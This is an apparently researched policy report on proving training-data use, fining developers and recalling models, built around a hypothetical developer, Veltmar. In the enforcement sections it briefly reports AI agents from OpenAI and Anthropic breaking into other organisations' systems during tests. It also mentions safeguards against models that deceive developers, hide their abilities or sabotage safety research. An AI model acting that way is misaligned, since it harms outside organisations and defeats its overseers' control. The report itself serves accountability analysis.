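Successful extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but Veltmar might have found them on a site that had copied the newspaper. (Whether memorised text makes the model itself an unlawful copy is a separate question that matters for deletion.) Failure to extract an article is only weak evidence that it wasn't used, since a model can learn from an article without being able to reproduce it, and the developer of a hosted model can filter out long quotations before users see them.

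### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular item, such as an article, was in the training set. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text usually raises the probabilities it assigns to that text. The tester therefore checks whether the model predicts the disputed article suspiciously well. Since some articles are easy to predict anyway, the stronger tests compare the result with that of a reference model, which is similar but did not train on the article.

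A test's true-positive rate is the share of training items it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other items it wrongly flags. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report a test's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard.

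Some of the strong published results for membership tests came from a faulty comparison. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as non-training items. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, report that other researchers trained a simple word-counting program to separate the two groups without consulting any model. The program, which had learned only how writing changed over the years, caught 94.7 per cent of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark.

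Wang and colleagues avoided this by using open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared data from before that point with data from after it. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the copy had been trained on them. None of six published tests for telling the groups apart did significantly better than chance overall on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

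Those six tests don't use reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out whether this was why the tests failed. They scored a test that used these models by the probability that it would rank a random training item above a random outside item, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 128 reference models and ordinary training, in which the model is trained on each item once, the score was below 0.7 at every model size and 0.553 for the largest model. The test worked better when a model was trained on its data twice. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the items this test detected and those they could extract, so neither method can replace the other.

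Reference models on this scale are not feasible for Veltmar, because training 128 copies of its model would take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or twenty times California's threshold.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment with a single, nearly perfect reference. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then re-ran a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, with the chosen documents inserted. The reference was the developer's own released model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents.

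The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. One exposure to a document raised the probability that the model gave each of its tokens by about 2 per cent on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. But documents varied so much that the test could rarely identify an individual insertion. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents, or 8.8 per cent after an adjustment for the noise in each document's score. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6 per cent.

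Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of document. A tester who knows where a document comes from and has similar unused documents for comparison can set a separate threshold for each source. Using separate thresholds raised the overall rate to 16.5 per cent, or 31.4 per cent with the noise adjustment. Without the adjustment, the test detected 52 per cent of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers from arXiv.

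Repeated exposure also raised the detection rate. For arXiv papers, the rate was 6 per cent after one exposure, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although the repeated-exposure figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. An article that many sites have copied is therefore a better candidate for testing than one that appeared once behind a paywall. Post-training preserved 89 per cent of the average effect, so Veltmar could not count on it to remove the evidence. But Veltmar's model has 200 times as many parameters as the one in the experiment, and nobody has shown that these rates apply to a model that large.

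### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that the publisher tests its whole archive and that Veltmar used 5,000 of the 100,000 articles, once each. If the test catches 3.8 per cent of training items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag

0.038 × 5,000 = 190 articles that Veltmar used

0.01 × 95,000 = 950 articles that Veltmar did not use

Only 190 of the 1,140 flagged articles, about 17 per cent, were in the training data, so an accusation based on a single flag would be wrong five times out of six. The proportion of correct flags depends on how much of the archive Veltmar used. If it had used half, 79 per cent of the flags would be correct, while if it had used 0.2 per cent, less than 1 per cent would be.

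Now suppose the real false-positive rate is 5 per cent, perhaps because Veltmar's model was trained on many similar articles from other newspapers. The test still correctly flags the same 190 articles, but it also flags 4,750 that Veltmar did not use. Fewer than 4 per cent of the flags are correct, so the publisher would do better by picking articles at random.

A stricter threshold may not solve the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the basic test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment caught only 0.19 per cent of training items. On the publisher's archive, that would mean about 10 correct flags and 95 false ones. The noise-adjusted test caught 2.94 per cent, which would give 147 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about two in five of its flags would still be wrong.

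### The unknown false-positive rate

Banaei and colleagues knew their false-positive rate because they controlled what went into the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can put a limit on this rate for a commercial model, and that membership inference therefore cannot prove that a developer used ordinary, unmarked data. In Veltmar's case, the rate is the probability that the test would give a result this strong if Veltmar had trained its model without the article. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model repeatedly without the article and with everything else unchanged. The publisher does not have Veltmar's data or training method, and could not afford the computation even if it did.

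Researchers have tried to estimate the rate by running the test on articles published after training ended. These articles discuss different events, so the comparison has the same fault as the Wikipedia benchmark. Another approach compares articles from just before and just after the developer's stated cutoff date. The two groups are more alike, but the test then covers only a few weeks of the archive. Veltmar might also have copied the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff. Its data would then include thousands of older articles but none of the tested ones.

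A defendant could easily show a judge weaknesses in membership inference tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that merely resemble training items, and describe how a company accused of misusing data could discredit an auditor by demonstrating this. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a more direct defence, in which the developer produces evidence that it could have obtained the same model without the disputed item. This defence does not work for unusual items, and a dishonest developer could use it as easily as an honest one.

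Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for a publisher working alone. The AI Office, however, can ask for the training data and search them for the articles, in which case it does not need membership inference. The test is most useful when the data are missing or nobody has yet persuaded an authority to ask for them. A few suspicious results may then justify further questions, even though they could not support a finding against Veltmar.

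### Planted markers and held-out data

A publisher can avoid the problem by preparing before anyone collects its articles. Suppose it adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of a web page. There are a billion possible numbers, and the publisher chose one by chance. It later measures how well the model predicts each possible number and finds the position of the real one in the ranking. If the model never trained on the page, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so

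false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible markers and k is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as proof. Accepting only the top 10 million out of a billion gives a rate of at most 1 per cent, without retraining anything or knowing what else is in the data. Zhang and colleagues call such a marker a canary. It must be truly random and must carry no information that would make other people repeat it. The publisher would also have to hope that Veltmar's data cleaning did not remove the hidden text.

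Watermarking spreads a similar signal through the visible text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on the text picks up a trace of this preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, a test can detect the trace with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. But few newspapers would want software to adjust their reporters' choice of words. Neither technique can show that Veltmar trained on articles it collected before the publisher began marking them.

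Dataset inference instead tests a whole collection at once, so the variation between documents averages out. It compares the suspect documents with similar ones that the developer definitely did not use. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a weaker reference, a copy of the model from before the last stage of training.

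A publisher with an archive of 100,000 articles can easily find 87 documents to test, but it lacks 87 comparable articles that Veltmar never had. Using poorly matched articles for comparison can produce a misleading result. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had not inserted with posts from StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The model had trained on many other arXiv papers and had become better at predicting papers in general. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper, and testing more documents does not remove its effect.

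Zhang and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts as comparison texts, as earlier work on dataset inference proposed, because finished articles differ from drafts and publication itself changes what a model learns. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use that name. A newspaper could deal with the first objection by writing two finished versions of an article and tossing a coin to decide which to publish, but the second objection would remain because other sites would quote only the published version.

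### Records from the developer

An honest developer could settle the matter more easily by keeping the right records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, in which the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then checks that these data could have produced the model.

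Before training, the developer computes a hash, a kind of checksum, of the whole dataset. The hash and a number that the developer picks together determine the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swapped one document for another, the order would change and no longer match the saved copies. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the finished model.

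The verifier next uses the fact that a model is temporarily best at predicting the data it has just seen. For each saved copy, it samples about 1 per cent of the data that the developer says the model saw just before the copy was saved, and checks for this effect. If something looks wrong, the verifier repeats that part of the training, much as it would when checking a declaration of compute. Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a model with 124 million parameters and estimated that the checks, without any repeated training, used 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For Veltmar that would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

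The method is good at showing that a developer used the data it declared, but much worse at showing that it used nothing else. The verifier cannot check for memorisation of documents it does not know about. Repeating part of the training can reveal additions if the verifier chooses the right segment, and it did so when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent extra data to one segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. A newspaper archive of 100,000 articles, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, would make up less than 0.001 per cent of Veltmar's training data.

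The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance.

A neutral platform that runs the training, like the prototype *AIBoMGen*, could close part of this gap, since it would handle every input. The prototype computes a hash of every input and output file and signs the list, so a verifier can later check whether a particular dataset is the one the developer used. In tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. However, developers cannot run their own code on the platform.

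A hash identifies an exact file, so if Veltmar had cleaned up the newspaper's articles and merged them into a larger file, the publisher could not find them by hashing its own copies. Someone would have to keep the dataset itself and search it. The record also covers only one training step. If the developer starts from an existing model, the record leaves out the data used to train that model, and the *AIBoMGen* paper leaves linking such records for future work. The platform does not judge whether the developer had a right to the data.

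None of this exists for most models already on sale, so disclosure in lawsuits matters. The useful documents in a data dispute include download logs, licence agreements, lists of datasets and messages between engineers. These can show where a text came from and whether staff knew it was a problem, neither of which a test of the model can reveal. A claimant normally needs less evidence to obtain documents than to win the case, so a few paragraphs extracted from the model may be more useful as grounds for disclosure than as proof of how much Veltmar copied.

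### When the records are missing

If Veltmar kept no records of its training data, the remaining evidence looks like this:

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish after release |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model | The text was in the training data, though perhaps from another source |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and preferably a reference model | Grounds for suspicion about a text |
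| Dataset inference | The same, plus comparable texts that the developer did not use | Probable use of a collection, if the comparison is fair |
| Planted markers | Markers that the owner added before the developer collected the data | Use of the marked text, with a known false-positive rate |
| Proof from saved copies | A data order fixed before training, and the saved weights | Nothing |
| Signed records | A signing system in place during training | Nothing |
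| Document disclosure | A court order or a regulator's request | Whatever emails, invoices and suppliers' files still show |

Every positive finding in the table is evidence that Veltmar used particular data. No method can show that it did not use the newspaper's archive, so Veltmar could not clear itself even if it were innocent.

Missing records should arguably count against the developer. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. If missing records carried no penalty, a developer with something to hide would have a reason to delete them. The developer can also keep records far more easily than anyone else can reconstruct them.

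But losing a record, or never making one, is different from refusing to hand one over, and a gap in the files does not show which texts Veltmar used. If a court treated the gap as proof of whatever was alleged, any publisher in Europe could claim that its archive was in the missing data. A small developer that had kept poor records in good faith could then face claims over work it had never used.

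It would be fairer to treat the missing records and the alleged use of data as separate matters. The AI Act requires technical documentation that describes the type and origin of the training data, so Veltmar would be in breach for not having it, whatever the data were. A court could first ask the publisher for some independent evidence of the alleged use, such as extracted text or a well-matched test of a collection. If the model reproduced several paywalled articles and Veltmar had no download logs, the court could reasonably require Veltmar to explain where the text came from. It would have even more reason to do so if Veltmar had deleted the logs after the publisher complained.

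## Fines and corrective orders that leave the model in service

A regulator that can prove a breach may decide to act against the developer and leave the model in service. Veltmar could pay a fine, publish the correct compute figure or carry out the evaluations it skipped, while its customers went on using the model. This avoids penalizing customers and downstream developers, who did nothing wrong.

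A regulator can fine a developer for a breach and also order it to correct the breach. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu EUR 200 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In October, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of its violations and gave the company four months to carry it out under an independent audit.

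### The EU procedure

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff ask a developer how it assesses and reduces risks, and they suggest improvements. The European Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which they are not enough.

The next step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. For Veltmar, the AI Office would ask for the chip-hours, token count and utilisation logs behind the declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A false answer would be an infringement separate from the original declaration.

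If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows it to demand the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, Veltmar could see the evaluators' questions and adjust the model to answer them well.

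The Commission may then open a structured dialogue, which is more formal than the earlier talks because it can end in a binding decision. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. A settlement could get Veltmar's evaluations done quickly, but it might also spare the company a fine. The Commission's procedural rules reduce this risk by letting it reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or if the decision to close the case relied on misleading information.

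Corrective orders come under Article 93. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all general-purpose developers;
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

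The word "request" is misleading, since the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

This list fits Veltmar's case badly. Veltmar omitted evaluations, risk assessment and security work, which are duties under Article 55, and the first item does not cover that article. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order Veltmar to correct its technical documentation at once, but not simply to perform its Article 55 duties. The Commission could order risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. Yet the third and harshest item is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission could probably still get the missing work done by accepting a commitment or threatening a fine for the continuing breach of Article 55. No court has yet ruled on how far the first item extends.

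The last step is a fine of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For Veltmar, with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is EUR 600 million. The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake is a defence only if Veltmar took reasonable care. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made.

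The same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation. Christoph puts the maximum for these failures at 1 per cent of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, but that does not match Article 101. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* attributes those lower figures to a different article, on AI systems.

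Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can also ask to see the file. If fined, it can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, for a continuing breach, from the day the breach ends. The period for Veltmar's false declaration therefore began on the day it made the declaration, but the period for the missing evaluations has not begun because that breach continues. Each formal step in the investigation, such as an information request, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

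### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

By early December the AI Office had sent requests for information but had not announced a fine or a corrective order. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the late August requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq describes two sets of questions, one about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another for companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

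In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

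Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson would say only that staff were assessing the replies. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, though Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Veltmar could not rely on this exemption because its model has been on sale for six months.

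Four months is too short to judge a regulator, but the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a fine can take. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports only two fines since then, EUR 120 million for X in December 2025 and the EUR 200 million for Temu. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached its preliminary findings on scam advertisements in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. If Veltmar's case also took 32 months to reach preliminary findings, the company might have replaced the model before it received them.

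The AI Office may well be slower. Christoph points out that the Digital Services Act had more enforcement staff, who had years of experience in competition cases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Penalties in American states

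Under California's SB 53, the state Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The statute gives no official an express power to suspend a model, withdraw it or order the developer to change it. In 2024, the legislature passed a bill that went further, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to undergo outside audits.

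New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines also leave the model in service. The higher maximum for later violations makes some difference to a developer that treats the first penalty as a routine expense, but little to one with revenues in the billions. Illinois has also passed a law. The Next Web reports that the New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than California's, but does not specify whether Illinois provides for larger penalties or any power over a model.

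A state may be able to obtain corrective orders even when its AI law does not provide for them. California's SB 53 does not, but when the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, he also asked the court to order changes at the company. If the court agrees, such orders could become available to the state.

A US Senate bill proposed by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A single violation lasting six months could therefore cost a developer up to about $46 million. Daily penalties suit continuing breaches because the developer saves money by ending the breach sooner. The EU uses such penalties under the Digital Services Act. According to the law firm Sorainen, the online marketplace AliExpress faces periodic payments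 under that act if it does not comply with an order to submit an action plan. It is less clear whether the AI Act allows them, because Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments among the factors for setting the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power to punish refers only to fines.

### The allegations against OpenAI in California

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both disputes depend on what OpenAI had promised in its safety frameworks.

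The first accusation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying risk. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was acting as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's own promises, the classification also required the company to install safeguards against misalignment before release. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have installed them.

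OpenAI denied any violation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the release.

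The second, simpler accusation came in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the new legal requirements. It sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each category, and to take different precautions at each tier. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

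OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document described how its practices matched particular regulations. The company assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project objects that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack brought to public attention.

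Neither accusation seems to have led to a public finding or penalty. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and its November lawsuit is about the Hugging Face attack.

If the accusations were correct, they would call for different remedies. OpenAI could assign and publish the missing tiers within weeks of an order, which would give the public most of the information it was promised. But it could not protect the people who had used GPT-5.3-Codex before any safeguards were in place. The possible penalties are modest in either case. Three releases without tiers would cost at most $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each category separately.

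### Is a fine only a price?

Critics of fines argue that a rich company will treat them as a cost of doing business. Whether it will depends on how much the company gains from the breach and how likely it is to be caught. A developer that cares only about money will comply if

probability of detection × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose that by skipping the evaluations Veltmar brought its model to market earlier and earned an extra EUR 200 million. The maximum EU fine is EUR 600 million, so the fine deters only if Veltmar expects a better than one-in-three chance of being caught. That figure assumes the maximum. With a smaller fine, the chance of detection has to be higher:

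| Fine if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of EUR 200 million |
|---|---|
| EUR 600 million, the EU maximum for Veltmar | More than 33 per cent |
| EUR 300 million | More than 67 per cent |
| EUR 200 million, the same as Temu's fine | Even certain detection only cancels the gain |
| About $1 million, one violation in California | No chance of detection is high enough |

SB 53 does not cover Veltmar. A $1 million penalty under the law could not deter a covered developer from a breach worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

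"Detection" here must also include proof. If the AI Office has a 50 per cent chance of suspecting Veltmar and a 60 per cent chance of then proving the case, the combined chance is only 30 per cent, and cheating is profitable on average even with the maximum fine. Delay weakens the fine further. If Veltmar could earn 10 per cent a year on its money and expected to pay in three years, a fine of EUR 600 million would deter it only as much as a fine of about EUR 450 million paid today. The chance of detection needed to deter it would rise to 44 per cent.

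Nobody knows the real chance of detection. Declarations are hard to check, which suggests that the chance could be low for a careful liar, particularly for data. A compute figure that many employees know to be false is much riskier. A regulator may find it easier to raise the chance of detection than the fine. For example, requiring developers to keep signed training records would cost an honest company little and would make a false account harder to sustain.

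A developer may also lose business, because banks and hospitals that rely on its documentation may not renew their contracts once they learn that some of it was false. If Veltmar thought its chance of being caught was one in five, the fine and the lost business together would have to exceed EUR 1 billion to deter it, so the lost business would have to exceed EUR 400 million. That is possible for a company of its size. But customers who have built products on a model often find it expensive to leave, and they can react only if the authority publishes what it found. Christoph claims that some platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission open investigations. This seems plausible, although he offers no measurements.

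Counting violations separately can make a small penalty large. If a court treated each day of a six-month breach as a new violation of SB 53, the maximum would be about $183 million. We don't know whether California courts will count this way, and a developer planning a breach need not assume they will. Separate counting discourages a cover-up more than it discourages the original breach, because lying to the AI Office after it starts asking questions exposes Veltmar to a fine on a second ground, when discovery is already much more likely than it was at first.

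Some people would punish individuals as well. Fines under Article 101 fall on the company, so an executive who approved a false figure might collect a bonus for the early release and leave before the Commission reached a decision. A personal fine or a ban from similar posts would change that executive's incentives even if it hardly changed the company's. But the right person can be hard to identify, because many people contribute to a declaration of compute and the person who signs it may be a compliance officer who trusted the engineers. Personal liability works best when the law requires a named senior person to certify the figure and gives that person access to the records behind it.

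A fine could also be tied to the profit from the breach. Taking away Veltmar's EUR 200 million would not deter it, because a company that loses its gain only when caught still profits on average. The fine would have to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. If that chance is one in five, the minimum is EUR 1 billion, or 5 per cent of Veltmar's turnover, which is over the AI Act's limit but within the 6 per cent that the Digital Services Act allows. The regulator would also have to estimate what Veltmar would have earned if it had obeyed the law. The gain is much smaller if the evaluations would have taken six weeks and revealed nothing than if they would have stopped the release. The company's own forecasts are likely to be the best evidence of the gain.

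A fine equal to the harm that a breach is expected to cause may be adequate for a late training summary. A company will then commit the breach only when the benefits exceed the harm, and society as a whole may be no worse off. This reasoning fails for the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent. The statute's definition starts at $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a violation, and no company can pay for a disaster that exceeds everything it owns. Fines can still give a developer a reason to take precautions against such an event, but they need to be large enough to affect its decisions before anything has gone wrong.

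All of this assumes that the developer weighs the likely penalty against the gain from breaking the rules. If Veltmar's engineers forgot to count the second stage of training, the threat of a fine would not have reminded them. But it might have persuaded the company to pay someone to check their count, which is a reason to punish negligence as well as deceit.

### When late compliance is enough

A corrective order gives the public what the developer owed, but late. How useful that is depends on what people would have done with it at the time and whether they can still do it.

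Documents often keep their value when they are published late, and late publication is enough for most readers. A newspaper publisher that reads Veltmar's training summary six months late can still complain or sue, and a downstream developer can still use the technical documentation to make its own product safer. Some harm may remain if, for example, the publisher signed a cheap licence in the meantime because it didn't know how much of its archive Veltmar had already taken.

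The missed notice to the Commission is harder to repair. If the developer had sent it on time, the AI Office could have asked about risks before the product was on sale. A notice sent now puts the model under the right supervision from now on, but it cannot restore that opportunity. The fine should reflect this loss because the order does not remedy it.

Evaluations are less useful after a model is released. Before release, a bad result might have led Veltmar to delay the launch, add safeguards or keep the weights private. After release, a bad result can still help protect future users of a hosted model, but if Veltmar published the weights, the evaluation may reveal a danger that the company can no longer control. Similarly, late security work protects the weights only if nobody has already stolen them.

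A late evaluation is also less trustworthy if the developer does it alone. By now Veltmar has customers, revenue and a legal case to defend, which give it reasons to find that the model was safe all along. The AI Office could have independent experts repeat the important tests, just as the Commission insisted on an outside audit of Temu's plan.

Sensible measures would require Veltmar to submit a corrected declaration with the underlying records within days, and the full evaluations within a few weeks. Because of the gap in Article 93, the AI Office might have to secure the evaluations through a binding commitment. Meanwhile, the public would keep using a model whose risks nobody had assessed. That is easier to accept if the model resembles others that experts have tested and found safe, and if Veltmar can change it on its own servers. If early results point to a serious danger, or if Veltmar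 misses the deadline, the AI Office can no longer justify leaving the model in service.

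## Suspension, withdrawal and recall

To interrupt a model's service, an authority can suspend, withdraw or recall the model. A suspension stops access until the developer meets certain conditions. A withdrawal stops further supply of the model on a market. A recall also covers copies already supplied, which their holders must return, take out of service or disable.

The European Commission can order a withdrawal or recall under the AI Act but had announced neither by early December 2026. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

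### How the measures work on different kinds of release

The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product safety law. If a toaster is liable to catch fire, shops withdraw it by taking it off their shelves, and the manufacturer recalls it by getting it back from customers. With an AI model, however, the difference depends on how the developer released it.

Suppose Veltmar runs its model only on its own servers. To suspend the model, Veltmar rejects users' requests until the AI Office lets it resume. Withdrawal and recall are harder to distinguish because no customer holds a copy. If Veltmar counts as supplying the model once, when a customer signs up, a withdrawal closes the service to new customers, and the AI Office needs a recall to cut off existing ones. But if every answer counts as a new supply, a withdrawal shuts down the whole service, leaving nothing to recall. An order to withdraw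 a hosted model should therefore specify whether existing customers keep their access.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company or another reseller. Veltmar could close its own website and still have thousands of users elsewhere, so each reseller has to remove the model from its catalogue and block software that already uses it. After Anthropic shut down two of its models in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to check their model names, aliases and fallback rules, and warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that managed services and secondary platforms might still send requests to a suspended model.

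If Veltmar published the weights, a suspension or withdrawal closes the official download page, but existing copies keep working. In a recall, Veltmar would have to rely on people to delete their copies when asked. An authority has more control over users who are obliged to obey it. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, because it feared that government data could reach Chinese intelligence. According to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, the order also covers other companies' products that incorporate DeepSeek models, but not privately owned computers. It works much like a recall within the government but does not affect copies elsewhere.

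| Measure | Hosted by the developer | Resold through clouds | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The developer blocks requests and can restore access quickly | Each reseller must also block and later restore access | New official downloads stop for a time |
| Withdrawal | New customers cannot join; existing ones may or may not keep access | Resellers remove the model from their catalogues | Official downloads end |
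| Recall | Existing customers lose access | Resellers disable the model for existing customers and delete any copies | Holders are asked or ordered to delete their copies |

### Whether the EU's definitions fit a model

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall in Article 3, but only for AI systems. Article 93, which gives the Commission its powers over developers of general-purpose models, applies the same words to models. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

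The definition of withdrawal needs little adjustment to fit general-purpose models. It covers any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and the Act's definition of making available on the market expressly includes general-purpose models, whether paid or free. Removing Veltmar's model from a cloud catalogue or closing a free download page would therefore count as withdrawal.

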